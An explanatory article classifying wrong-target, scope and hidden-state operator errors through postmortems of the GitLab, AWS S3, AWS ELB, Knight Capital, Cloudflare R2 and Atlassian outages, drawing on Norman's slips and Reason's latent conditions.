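# Wrong-target and hidden-state errors in infrastructure outages, and what they predict for AI agents

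## What are wrong-target and hidden-state errors?

People who run large computer systems do much of the daily upkeep by giving commands, such as emptying a directory, taking servers out of service, or switching on a new version. Nearly all of these commands are routine. A wrong-target or hidden-state error occurs when a routine command does damage because the operator was mistaken about what it would act on or about the system's state.

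On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to empty a directory on a standby database server but emptied it on the live one instead. GitLab.com went down for about 18 hours and permanently lost about six hours of changes to its database, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). Four weeks later, a member of the team behind S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), entered one input incorrectly in a command meant to remove a few servers. The command removed more servers than intended, and S3 in the Northern Virginia region took more than four hours to return to normal, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital began sending customer orders through new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers, and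 that server ran old code instead. In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions, and the company lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Of the three incidents, only GitLab's exactly fits the description "right command, wrong target". Emptying the directory was a reasonable next step on the standby server, whose data was already gone, and the only mistake was doing it on the live server instead. Amazon's incident fits loosely at best, since the command removed more servers than its author intended, including some that two other parts of S3 depended on. Knight's does not fit, because the customer orders went to the intended servers, but one of those servers did not hold the software Knight thought it held. A clearer name on the live server might have prevented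 GitLab's mistake, but clearer names would not have helped Knight, where nobody had confused one server with another.

### Targets, selectors and state

The *target* of a command is the machine, database, environment or set of objects it acts on. Companies usually keep at least two environments: *production*, which serves users, and *staging*, a copy for trying things out. GitLab copied its production database into staging every 24 hours so that engineers could test changes more safely. Such copying makes tests realistic, but it also means the two environments can look much the same to someone logged in to them.

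Databases often come in pairs. The *primary* takes the live traffic, and the *secondary* keeps a running copy and can take over if needed. GitLab called its two servers db1 and db2.

A *selector* is the part of a command, or of the setting in which someone runs it, that picks out the target. It can be a hostname, a list of IDs, a filter, or a flag that means "production". A hostname normally points to one machine. In Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, many objects will normally carry the same label, according to Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors*. A command that selects by label acts on every object that carries the label when the command runs. The selector can also be outside the command. An engineer who logs in to a server and deletes a directory there chose the server by logging in, perhaps an hour earlier, and the deletion command doesn't name it.

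*State* means the facts about a system at a given moment that determine what a command will do. They include its software versions and settings, the surviving copies of its data, and the other services that depend on it.

Most of what outsiders know about such outages comes from *postmortems*. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, its causes, the response to it and the steps meant to prevent a repeat. Google wants these records to be "blameless", on the assumption that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The practice encourages candour, but the company that suffered the outage still chooses what to publish. AWS, for instance, did not publish the faulty input or the number of servers lost. A regulator, not the company, wrote the Knight record, and Knight accepted the regulator's order without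 admitting or denying the findings.

### Sorting a case

In a *wrong-target error*, someone runs a command suited to one target on a different one. In a *scope error*, the command reaches more objects, or a higher level of the system, than the operator intended. In a *hidden-state error*, the command reaches its intended target but does harm because the system is not in the state the operator believed it was in. "Command" here includes actions such as installing a program or switching on a feature.

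Two questions are enough to sort most cases:

1. Would the command have done harm on the target the operator meant? If not, this is a wrong-target error (it landed somewhere else) or a scope error (it reached too much).
2. If it would, would it also have done harm in the state the operator believed the system to be in? If not, this is a hidden-state error.

The category excludes cases where both answers are yes and cases where no command set off the trouble, which rules out bad plans, ordinary bugs and hardware faults. In *Understanding adverse events* (1995), the psychologist James Reason makes a related distinction between failures of execution, such as slips and lapses, and mistakes, which are failures of planning or problem solving. His distinction differs from the one used here, because a hidden-state error often starts from a plan that is sound except for one false belief, and some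 of these errors would count as mistakes in his scheme.

The first question is enough to classify the GitLab and Amazon outages. Emptying the standby's directory would have done no harm, and S3's designers built it to survive the loss of a few servers. Knight's case needs the second question, because the orders went where Knight meant to send them. The evidence there is unusually clear, since the seven servers that had the new code processed the same kind of order correctly. If all eight had been in the state Knight believed they were in, the launch would have passed without incident.

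Knight's technician created the hidden state days before the launch by skipping a server. That omission could be called the real error, and it looks like a scope error in reverse, but it caused no loss until the launch, when the new kind of order reached that server.

A case may carry two labels. The second comes from asking question 2 about the target the command actually hit: would the damage have been as great if the system had been in the state people believed it was in? At Amazon, the damage would probably have been smaller. AWS had not fully restarted one of the affected subsystems in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. After the deletion at GitLab, engineers looked for their regular database backups, found none, and had to restore from a slow staging copy. In both outages, the error named by the first label started the damage, and hidden state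 accounts for much of how long it lasted.

The answers to both questions depend on what the operator intended and believed, and published accounts often include little about either. GitLab did state explicitly that the engineer thought the session was on the secondary. When a postmortem includes only the command and its effect, classifying the error is partly guesswork.

### Slips and mode errors

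In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, some 200 from his own collection, to work out how people come to do things they did not intend. He calls such an act a *slip*. In one example, a person meant to toss a soiled T-shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, in another room. Norman's explanation is that the person's intention described the goal too loosely, so another container of similar shape also fit the description. Two database servers whose names differ by one digit are at least as easy to confuse.

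A *mode error* is a slip in which someone misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in another. For example, an office worker whose phone rang picked up the receiver and shouted "Come in" at it. According to Norman, people who make these errors form the intention properly, choose a suitable act and carry it out well; their only mistake is misreading the situation. The name comes from text editors that treat the same keystrokes as text in one mode and as commands in another, and computers were the most common source of examples in his collection. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo.

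GitLab's deletion is close to a pure mode error, with the server corresponding to the editor's mode. It also resembles the T-shirt example. Norman warned that most slips have several causes, so insisting on a single one is of little use.

The other two outages are harder to classify. AWS wrote only that one of the inputs was "entered incorrectly", which could mean that someone made a typing slip or that they typed what they intended but had the wrong value in mind. At Knight, missing the server might also have been a slip, since skipped steps are one of Norman's categories, but the SEC did not establish why the technician missed it. The outage did not require another slip on the morning of the launch.

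### The one-check test

If a person misread the situation, the obvious remedy is to show it to them clearly. A summary of Norman's later design rules, in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, recommends making the state of the system clearly available to the user. This suggests a *one-check test* for every such outage: would a single read-only look, taken just before the command, have revealed the danger? A read-only look displays information and changes nothing.

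GitLab passes the test easily, because the server's name would have been enough to reveal the mistake. GitLab's list of repairs included a change to the command prompt, the text a server prints before each line of input, so that engineers could more easily tell hosts and environments apart. Amazon probably passes, because a list of the servers about to be removed would have been longer than the engineer expected, though AWS did not say whether the tool could produce one. Knight passes based on the SEC's conclusion that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have exposed the missed server and averted the losses.

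A pass means only that the operator could have found the warning, not that they had any reason to look for it. In a mode error they typically have none, because they are already sure of the answer. Norman made a similar point, that people can catch their own slips only if whatever monitors the action first detects a gap between what they intended and what is happening. GitLab's engineer noticed the mistake and stopped the deletion a second or two later, but about 300 GB was already gone.

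The test can also fail because nothing displayed would have helped the operator avoid the error. In a later essay, Norman cites a 1989 news item about a computer operator at Exxon who lost his job for erasing copies of thousands of documents with potentially important information about the Alaskan oil spill. The operator protested that none of the tapes had a "Do Not Destroy" label. Norman thought the report had too little detail to judge the case. If the operator was right, though, he could not have learned from the labels which tapes to keep.

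### Active failures and latent conditions

Slips explain GitLab fairly well but hardly explain Knight. A distinction that Reason developed from the inquiries into Chernobyl, the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and other accidents of the 1980s is more useful for Knight. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguishes two ways in which people contribute to a disaster. *Active failures* are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, usually by someone at the controls. *Latent failures* are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until some local trigger brings it out. For example, leaving a flat battery in a smoke alarm does no harm until a pan left on the stove catches fire.

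Reason later changed the second term to *latent conditions*. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) says the decisions behind them may be mistaken, "but they need not be". The milder word suits computer systems. Knight, for example, stopped using its old code in 2003 but left it on the servers, where it did no damage for nine years. Backups that fail silently are another common case. Well before GitLab had this problem, Haubert wrote in *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System* that an invisible error in a backup can persist until someone tries to recover the data.

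A latent condition is a weakness in the system, and a hidden-state error is the event in which a command triggers it. Hidden state can be as recent as a setting a colleague changed five minutes ago.

Reason argues that nobody can foresee every trigger, but people who know a system and have access to it can look for its latent weaknesses and repair them in advance. He supported this with an analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants in 1983–84, which identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for data centres, but it shows how much an inquiry can miss if it stops at the last person to touch the controls.

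The loss of the Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 in 1988 combined a slip with a latent condition. As Norman retells it from a report in *Science* magazine, a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The garbled command triggered a test routine that was meant only for use on the ground but was still in the spacecraft's memory, and the probe went into a tumble and never recovered. The magazine attributed the loss to "malignant bad luck", while Norman blamed the design of a command language in which one missing letter could have such an effect. The target was the right one, so this was not a wrong-target error. If the controllers had forgotten that the routine was still there, it was a hidden-state error similar to Knight, but Norman does not report whether they knew.

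Reason compared latent failures to pathogens resident in the body, but he acknowledged that the comparison was "far from being a workable theory" and would be useless if people could identify such failures only after the accident. The one-check test has the same weakness. Knight's staff could have compared the code on eight servers, but they could also have checked many other things that week, nearly all of which were in order. Which check mattered became clear only after the losses.

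## How does a correct command reach the wrong machine or environment?

Knight's staff had no particular reason to look at their eighth server, but GitLab's engineers had been working on their two database servers for some time when an engineer emptied the wrong one. They were in the middle of a repair, which explains much of how a harmless command came to run on the live machine.

### GitLab's evening, step by step

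At about 17:20, an engineer took a snapshot of GitLab's production database by hand, six hours before he deleted that database. He wanted to try pgpool-II, a program that shares queries among several database servers, in the staging environment, an experiment unrelated to the deletion. GitLab normally copied production into staging automatically at 01:00 UTC, but he wanted fresher data.

Around 19:00 the load on production rose, and GitLab took several hours to bring it under control. Many users could not post comments. GitLab suspected spammers, but later found that part of the load came from a background job trying to delete a GitLab employee's account and all its data. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and GitLab had accidentally scheduled the account for removal.

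The load then broke replication, the copying of changes from db1 to db2. GitLab uses the database program PostgreSQL, in which a secondary stays current by replaying the primary's write-ahead log, a record of every change. The primary keeps this log in segments and discards old ones. Under the load, db2 fell so far behind that db1 discarded segments db2 had not yet copied. GitLab kept no archive of them, so db2 could not catch up and someone had to rebuild it.

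PostgreSQL's tool for this job, pg_basebackup, copies the whole database from the primary and needs an empty data directory. One of the engineers therefore wiped the data directory on db2 and started the tool. This first wipe was necessary and was done on the correct server.

pg_basebackup hung and printed nothing useful, even with detailed output turned on. After a few tries, it gave an error that db1 had no replication connections available, so the engineers raised the limit on db1 from 3 to 32. PostgreSQL then failed to restart and gave an error about semaphores, an operating-system resource it uses to coordinate its processes. The cause was another setting, which allowed 8,000 simultaneous connections and had worked for almost a year. The engineers cut it to 2,000 and db1 restarted, but pg_basebackup still hung. One engineer ran it under strace, which lists the requests a program makes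 to the operating system, and learned only that it was waiting for something.

According to the first incident note, which GitLab (2017) published the next day, the engineer had mentioned earlier that night that he was about to sign off, since it was around 23:00 where he was, but he stayed because replication had failed. By now he was frustrated, in good part because the connection setting had suddenly stopped working, according to the public notes GitLab kept during the night, saved by zph (2017) in *Database Incident*. Inexperience doesn't explain what followed, because the engineer had just qualified for promotion to senior developer, as GitLab (2017) announced in March.

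At about 23:30 he decided to clear the data directory on db2 once more. He ran the deletion on db1.

GitLab never explained how the engineer came to be on db1. The order of the work suggests that, if he had a session open on each server, he may have kept typing in the one he had used last. Rebuilding a secondary takes work on both servers. He had changed settings and restarted PostgreSQL on db1, and his next task was back on db2.

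### Why he repeated a step that had already worked

The tool was probably waiting rather than stuck, as Banck (2017) explained in *gitlab post-mortem*, a message sent to the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list the day after GitLab's postmortem appeared. Before pg_basebackup copies anything, it requests a checkpoint, in which the primary writes the changes it holds in memory to disk. Nothing arrives on the secondary until the checkpoint finishes, and by default PostgreSQL spreads this work over a long period to avoid slowing down users' queries. Another GitLab engineer, who was not around that evening, knew about this silent wait and put it at up to ten minutes. Neither GitLab's instructions nor PostgreSQL's documentation described it clearly.

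The engineer on duty therefore could not tell whether the silent program was waiting or had failed. According to the postmortem, he guessed that files left in db2's data directory by the earlier attempts were blocking the copy. That diagnosis was wrong, so clearing the directory again on db2 would have achieved nothing. The command was "correct" only in the sense that it would have done no harm on the server he meant.

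The PostgreSQL developers disagreed about how much of this was their tool's fault. Magnus Hagander wrote that he had seen the silent wait confuse a number of people. Tomas Vondra doubted that a clearer message would prevent mistakes like GitLab's, because it was "a helluva jump" from a waiting program to removing a data directory. He also pointed out that a non-empty directory is a local problem, and the tool has no reason to wait when it could report an error. According to GitLab's postmortem, the tool normally does report one. Robert Haas replied that GitLab's other mistakes were no reason to leave the silent wait in place.

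Vondra's logic is sound, but it requires the engineer to put a lot of trust in the tool. Earlier that evening pg_basebackup had hung without explanation, and it had reported a real fault, the shortage of connections, only after a few tries. After that, an engineer had some reason to suspect that another silent hang meant another fault. *Clarify the role of checkpoint at the begininng of base backups*, a change by Hagander and Banck, added a message about the checkpoint to the tool's detailed output and explained the wait in the documentation. Hagander later applied the change to older releases as far back as 9.4.

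### What was left to restore from

When the engineer stopped the deletion, about 4.5 GB of the database remained. In the live notes, colleagues considered recovering the deleted files from the disk and ruled it out a few lines later.

Normally GitLab could have switched to the secondary, but the secondary was empty. The engineer knew this because he had helped try to refill it, but it can't have seemed relevant when he thought he was deleting an empty directory. Nobody had checked the other facts that determined how much damage the deletion would do.

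GitLab's regular backups came from pg_dump, a program that exports a PostgreSQL database to a file. A scheduled job was supposed to run it every 24 hours and upload the result to Amazon S3, but when the engineers checked, the S3 bucket was empty. GitLab's installation package supported PostgreSQL 9.2 and 9.6, and chose between them by reading a version file in the database's data directory. The backup job ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the package fell back to 9.2. The live database ran 9.6, and pg_dump 9.2 stopped with an error each time. This was also a small environment error, because the package inferred the database's version from a machine that did not hold the database.

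GitLab's backup job emailed a warning whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected those emails because GitLab had not set up DMARC sender authentication for messages from scheduled jobs. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing whether data could be restored from the backups, so nobody questioned the lack of warnings.

GitLab also used disk snapshots from Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that hosted its servers, but only for its file servers. It hadn't enabled them for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. Database snapshots might not have helped much anyway, since restoring a snapshot could take days and once took more than a week.

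That left two snapshots made with LVM, a Linux disk-management system, which GitLab used to copy production into staging. The automatic one was almost 24 hours old. The engineer had taken the other by hand that afternoon for his experiment, and GitLab used that one. If he hadn't taken it, GitLab would have lost nearly a day of changes instead of about six hours.

The restoration was slow because GitLab, to save money, ran staging on network disks that Azure limited to about 60 megabits per second. Copying the database back to production took around 18 hours. The staging process had also removed webhooks, the automatic messages that GitLab sends to customers' other systems, so that tests wouldn't trigger them. The engineers had to recover those separately from the original snapshot. They also moved every counter that assigns ID numbers forward by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse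 the IDs of lost ones.

GitLab estimated that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, at least 5,000 comments, and roughly 700 new user accounts. Code repositories and wikis survived because GitLab stored them elsewhere. It later used the repositories to recreate lost projects, but without their issues or merge requests. A company spokesperson had called the lost data "peripheral metadata". In *GitLab.com successfully restores data from a staging server* (2017), The Register doubted that many developers would accept that description.

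### If the deletion had come earlier

GitLab's accounts do not discuss what would have happened if the engineer had made the same mistake at the first wipe, emptying db1 while db2 still held its data, but they contain enough detail to make an inference. According to the first incident note, db2 was then about 4 GB behind, in a database of around 300 GB. EDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), a comment from a company that specialises in PostgreSQL, described a lag of that size as normal at times.

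GitLab could then probably have made db2 the new primary. According to the postmortem, this was impossible on the night because db2 had been wiped. GitLab would have lost only the changes db2 had not yet received, much less than six hours' worth, and would have avoided the 18-hour copy from staging. This assumes that db2's data was intact, and nothing in GitLab's accounts suggests otherwise.

The first wipe was correct, but it removed the one copy that would have made a later mistake on db1 bearable, before a replacement existed. Until pg_basebackup finished, any serious damage to db1, whether from a mistyped command or a failed disk, would have caused much the same disaster.

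### Did every backup fail?

Many people who retell the story say that none of GitLab's five backup mechanisms had been working. Voss writes this, and the headline of InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) leaves a similar impression. The claim goes back to GitLab, which wrote in its first incident note that of five backup or replication techniques, none was working reliably or had even been set up. But in the next sentence, GitLab reported that it had restored a six-hour-old backup.

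The postmortem lists four techniques rather than five. The pg_dump backups did not exist, and Azure snapshots were not enabled for the databases. Replication had broken down, and the data on both servers was gone. Only the LVM snapshots worked as intended, although GitLab had designed them to copy data to staging, not for disaster recovery. The popular version is right about the neglect, but it omits that GitLab restored the site from a copy nobody had counted as a backup.

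The two GitLab documents differ in other ways too.

| | First incident note, 1 February | Postmortem, 10 February |
|---|---|---|
| Database load becomes a problem | 18:00, worse at 21:00 | About 19:00 |
| Replication fails | 22:00 | About 23:00 |
| Deletion on db1 | After 23:00, stopped at 23:27 | About 23:30 |
| Reason for the second wipe | The directory existed, though empty | The directory might contain leftover files |
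| Amount deleted | All but about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB | Around 300 GB |
| Period of lost data | 17:20 to 23:25 | 17:20 to 00:00 in one place, 17:20 to 23:30 in another |
| Site restored | 18:14 the next day | Around 18:00 the next day |

The live notes give the database size as 310 GB. None of these differences changes the order of events, and the postmortem marks most of its times as approximate. The one-hour discrepancy about replication does affect how long the engineer had been struggling when he made the mistake, which was nearly an hour and a half according to the first note and half an hour according to the postmortem. The lost period more likely ended at 23:25 or 23:30 than at midnight, because the deletion was stopped at 23:27.

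### AWS, 24 December 2012

GitLab's engineer noticed his mistake within seconds, but an AWS developer who seems to have made the same kind of error four years earlier did not notice it.

The service involved was Elastic Load Balancing, which passes requests from the internet to a customer's servers. AWS manages its load balancers from a separate "control plane", which keeps records of how each one is set up, including which servers it sends requests to. At 12:24 p.m. Pacific time, someone ran a maintenance process against the production copy of these records and deleted part of them, according to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012).

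Customers' traffic was unaffected at first, because a running load balancer did not need the missing records. Customers saw errors only when they tried to manage existing load balancers, which was confusing because they could still create and manage new ones. While AWS's team spent the next couple of hours on these errors, routine changes began to do more serious damage. Whenever a load balancer had to grow, shrink or change its settings, the control plane used the incomplete records and misconfigured it.

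The team found the missing records only when it examined the degraded load balancers closely. At 17:02, more than four and a half hours after the deletion, it switched off the automatic changes. At its peak, the outage affected only 6.8% of running load balancers, but Netflix and Heroku were among the customers hit, Miller (2012) reported on Christmas Day in *Amazon Cloud Back Online After Major Christmas Outage*.

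Recovery was slow here as well, taking most of a day even though AWS, unlike GitLab, had a recoverable copy of the records from immediately before the deletion. AWS's first method of restoring them took several hours and produced nothing usable. A second worked at 02:45 on Christmas morning, and the team then had to merge in everything that had changed since the deletion. Almost all the affected load balancers were working again by 10:30.

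Calling this a wrong-target error takes some guesswork. AWS wrote that the process was "inadvertently run against the production ELB state data", which probably means the developer intended to run it somewhere else, such as a test environment, though AWS did not say where. If the developer intended to run it on production but on fewer records, it was a scope error. AWS did say that the developer could reach production only because a misconfiguration had made their access permanent, when it should have required approval each time.

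### Cloudflare, 21 March 2025

In the third case, production had problems because it did not receive a command. Cloudflare, which runs network and storage services for websites, has a storage product called R2. Customers' requests to R2 pass through a program called the R2 Gateway, which uses a credential, in effect a username and password, to access the stored data. Cloudflare regularly replaces this credential for security by creating a new one, installing it in the Gateway, and deleting the old one.

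*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how engineers installed a new credential on the wrong copy of the Gateway, which has a production and a development version. At 20:19 UTC, they ran two commands in Wrangler, Cloudflare's deployment tool, and left the flag that selects production, `--env production`, out of both. Wrangler used its default environment instead, so the credential went to a copy that served no customers. At 20:37, believing that production had the new credential, the engineers deleted the old one.

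Production was still using it. The deletion took about an hour to spread through the storage system, so failures began only at 21:38 and built up gradually. Over the next 67 minutes, every write to R2 failed, along with about 35% of reads. An intermediate cache served the remaining reads. Cloudflare lost no data.

Because availability was falling slowly, the engineers wrongly suspected that the new credential was not spreading properly through the storage system. They created another one and installed it at 22:30. Nobody had yet questioned where the commands were going, so they left out the flag again and the second credential also went to the wrong place. Six minutes later they looked at production's release history and found that both credentials had gone to a non-production version. They installed one in production at 22:45, and service recovered at once.

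Cloudflare's outage involved both kinds of error. Installing the new credential was a wrong-target error, but it did no harm by itself. The damage came from deleting the old credential while production still needed it. That was a hidden-state error like Knight's, though the hidden state had existed for only 18 minutes.

### When the selector is a default

To delete a directory on the wrong server, someone has to be working on that server. At Cloudflare, leaving out the environment flag was enough to send a command to the wrong environment. A missing flag is also harder to spot than a wrong one, because a command without the flag looks complete, while a reader can notice `--env staging` in a command meant for production.

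The kind of damage depends on where the default points. Wrangler's default pointed away from production, which is usually safer, and the omission did no harm until a second step relied on it. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) describes a case in which the default pointed to production. In March 2019, an engineer was testing a procedure for restoring the university's own GitLab installation from a backup. The engineer had accidentally changed the procedure's default target from "test" to "production" and had not noticed, so the test overwrote the live site with an older copy. The live site lost nearly 22 hours of data, most of which the university later made available on a separate site. Staff blamed the first signs of trouble on an unrelated load spike that was happening at the same time.

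Cambridge's case shows that the same command can act on a different target after a default changes. Anyone who remembered the restore procedure as safe would have been right until then. Settings outside the command can also change its target. Cloudflare (2025) announced in November that Wrangler would also take its environment from a variable called CLOUDFLARE_ENV, unless the command contains `--env`. The feature is convenient for automated builds and lets a team set the right environment once, but the same Wrangler command, without the flag, can act on different environments in two terminal windows.

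### What one look would have revealed

The GitLab outage passes the one-check test because checking the server's name would have revealed the mistake. The live notes include a proposal to show the full hostname in the prompt "instead of just" db1, which suggests that at least some screens already showed the short name. The engineer may therefore have had the name in front of him when he typed the command.

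Listing the directory's contents would have been a better check, and he had a reason to do it because he suspected that there were leftover files in it. On db2 he would have found the directory empty and could have dropped the theory, while on db1 he would have seen an entire database. He could also have run `SHOW transaction_read_only`, a query that PostgreSQL's documentation gives for distinguishing a standby from a primary on versions as old as GitLab's. That night db2 had no database left to run the query, so getting any value back would have been a warning that he was on the wrong machine.

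These checks would have prevented the deletion, but none of them would have shown how much was at stake. To learn that, someone would have had to open the backup storage, check the Azure settings and remember that db2 was empty. Those are separate checks, and most of them should be done routinely rather than in the minute before a command.

Checking the target first would probably have caught the error at AWS too, if the developer could see which environment the process was about to change. We have to assume the developer could, because AWS did not publish how the process selected its data. This check mattered more at AWS than at GitLab, because after the command ran there was no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

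At Cloudflare, the most useful time to check was after the first command. The engineers needed to check production itself before they deleted the old credential. Checking that the installation had worked would not have been enough, because it had worked in the default environment. Jones writes that they should have confirmed which credential the Gateway was using, and admits that they had no proper way to see it at the time. They did have production's release history, which led them to the cause at 22:36 and could have shown them the same thing at 20:36, a minute before the deletion.

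## How does a command reach more than was intended?

The command that took down Amazon S3 on 28 February 2017 removed more of the service than the engineer intended. The engineer meant to change the live service, had permission to do so, and was following an established procedure, so checking the environment would not have helped.

### Amazon's morning, step by step

S3 stores files, known as objects, for other companies' websites and programs. That morning its billing system was running more slowly than expected, and the S3 team was looking for the cause. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an engineer on the team ran a command from a playbook, a set of instructions for a recurring job. According to AWS, the engineer intended to remove a small number of servers from one of the subsystems used by the billing process. AWS did not explain how this would have helped. One of the command's inputs was wrong,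 so it removed a larger set of servers, which supported two other subsystems.

The *index* subsystem holds the metadata and location of every object in the region. S3 needs it for all four basic requests, which are GET (fetch an object), LIST (show which objects exist), PUT (store an object) and DELETE (remove an object). The *placement* subsystem finds space for new objects, so only PUT requests use it, and it cannot work properly without the index. Losing the index stopped all four kinds of request, while losing placement alone would have stopped only PUT requests.

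AWS's engineers had routinely removed and replaced servers since S3's launch, but this time they removed so many that both subsystems needed a full restart. S3 could not answer requests during the restart.

By 12:26 p.m., nearly three hours after the command, the index had enough capacity to begin answering GET, LIST and DELETE requests. It recovered fully at 1:18. Placement could start recovering only once the index was working, and finished recovering at 1:54, when customers could again store objects normally. The outage lasted 4 hours and 17 minutes.

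Other AWS services in the region kept data in S3 and also had trouble. Customers had problems launching new virtual servers, and some services had a backlog to clear afterwards. *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) names Slack and Trello among the products affected. For the first two hours, AWS could not update individual services' entries on its public status page because the console for editing them also depended on S3. It used Twitter and a banner on the page instead.

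### Why did losing servers force a restart?

AWS did not say why the subsystems could not keep running more slowly until engineers put the servers back. A 2025 talk by two S3 engineers, Seth Markle and James Bornholt, suggests possible reasons, according to an automatic transcript posted by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

Markle explained that the index keeps copies of each entry on several servers, and that a read or write succeeds only if it reaches a majority of them. In his example with three servers, one can fail without customers noticing, but if two fail, no majority remains and requests for that entry fail. Such a system can lose servers with no visible effect up to a point and then stop abruptly. That would explain why S3 stopped, but not why AWS had to restart the servers it still had.

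Overload might explain the restart. When a server gets too slow, Bornholt said, clients give up waiting and send their requests again, but the abandoned requests stay in the server's queue. The server can then spend all its time on requests that nobody is waiting for, long after the original problem has passed. Restarting it would empty the queue. Justin Garrison, who hosts the podcast *Fork Around and Find Out*, similarly suggested in an episode about the outage in December 2025 that too much traffic was reaching too few servers, and that adding servers would not have been enough.

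This is conjecture, since Markle and Bornholt were describing S3 as it worked in 2025 and did not discuss the 2017 outage. AWS had to restart two S3 subsystems in Northern Virginia in 2017, although Bornholt remarked that "obviously" nobody can turn S3 off and on again to clear such a failure.

### How hidden state lengthened the outage

The hidden state here was how slow a full restart had become. AWS had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. Restarting them and checking that all the metadata was intact took longer than AWS expected.

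AWS did not publish how long it had expected the restart to take, so the extra time cannot be calculated. Even a well-rehearsed restart would have taken a while, and placement would still have had to wait for the index, so hidden state does not account for all 4 hours and 17 minutes.

AWS had already planned to divide the index further later that year into smaller partitions, or "cells", which engineers can restart and test separately. It began that work immediately after the outage. The engineer who entered the command had no reason to think about any of this, because removing a few billing servers would not have caused a restart.

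### What AWS left out

Besides the incorrect input and the number of servers, AWS left out what the tool displayed before or after the engineer ran the command.

The label "scope error" is slightly uncertain without the input. AWS wrote that the command removed "a larger set of servers" than intended, which suggests it removed the intended servers along with many others. If the engineer had instead named a different subsystem and the command had left the billing servers alone, the mistake would have been closer to a wrong-target error.

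People who retell the story tend to fill these gaps. King called the error "a simple typo", though AWS did not say it was one. She also described a period of nearly six hours, but her start and end times are less than four and a half hours apart. Garrison said the command removed more than 50% of the index and placement servers. AWS gave no such figure, and Garrison, who once worked at Amazon, said he had no special knowledge of the outage.

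### Atlassian, 5 April 2022

Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira and Confluence, published far more about its own scope error. It had bought an app called Insight and built the app's features into one of its products, so it wanted to delete the old standalone version from customers' sites. A *site* here is the container for all the Atlassian products that one customer uses at one web address. Engineers already had a script for deleting the app.

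According to Atlassian's post-incident review (2022), the team that requested the deletion was supposed to supply the ID of each copy of the app, but instead supplied the IDs of the sites where the app was installed. The script passed these IDs to an API (an interface through which programs instruct a system) that accepted both app and site IDs and deleted whatever they referred to. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, the script deleted 883 entire sites belonging to 775 customers.

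The script had passed three checks before that:

- Colleagues reviewed it, but they concentrated on which part of the API it called and how. They did not look up what the IDs referred to.
- Engineers tested it in staging, where the customers' IDs did not exist, so the test could not show that they were the wrong kind.
- Engineers ran it in production on 30 sites, and it deleted only the app. Someone had collected those 30 IDs before the misunderstanding, and they were correct.

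All three checks tested the script, and the script worked. Starting with only 30 sites may even have made things worse by giving the engineers more confidence in the next run, which used a different kind of ID.

The script deleted the sites one after another, so in principle someone could have stopped it partway. A customer filed the first support ticket at 07:46, by which time the script would have deleted about 300 sites, assuming a steady pace. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script was deleting sites through a standard procedure. The company connected the ticket to the script at 08:53, nearly an hour after the last deletion.

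Recovery took up to 14 days. Unlike GitLab, Atlassian had working backups, and it reported that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But each of its databases held data from many customers. Rolling back a whole database would have undone the recent work of unaffected customers, so engineers had to extract the data for each deleted site. They had a procedure for restoring one site, but none for restoring hundreds.

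Their first method replaced each deleted site with a new one that had new IDs. It took about 70 steps and around 48 hours for each batch of sites, so the full recovery would have taken three weeks. They then worked out how to re-create the deleted records under their old IDs, which removed more than half the steps and cut the time to about 12 hours. The last customers got their sites back on 18 April.

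The script had also deleted site addresses and the contact details of site administrators. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most of the affected customers could not use it to report that their site had disappeared.

In an earlier account, Atlassian's chief technology officer wrote that the script could either mark items for deletion, which is recoverable, or delete them permanently, and that the engineers ran it "with the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs" (TechRadar, 2022). The later, much longer review does not mention the mode. If the earlier account is right, Atlassian lost whole sites because of the wrong IDs, and the wrong mode helps explain why it could not restore them quickly.

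### Cloudflare, 6 February 2025

Six weeks before the misplaced credential that Jones describes, Cloudflare's R2 storage service had another outage. A staff member was handling a routine complaint about a phishing site hosted on R2. At 08:12 UTC, they disabled the production R2 Gateway when they should have disabled only the reported storage bucket or web address, according to Cloudflare (2025).

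Every R2 operation failed for 59 minutes. The stored data was safe because the storage systems behind the Gateway kept running, but Cloudflare lost some of the logs it was delivering to customers, including up to 13.6% of those going to R2.

Cloudflare's teams run their services in internal accounts. The system for handling abuse complaints could act on those accounts as well as customers' accounts, and nobody had configured it to recognise them and block attempts to disable anything in them. Cloudflare did not say how the staff member got from a phishing address to the Gateway, or what the screen showed when they confirmed the action. It attributed the outage mainly to missing system controls, and also to operator training.

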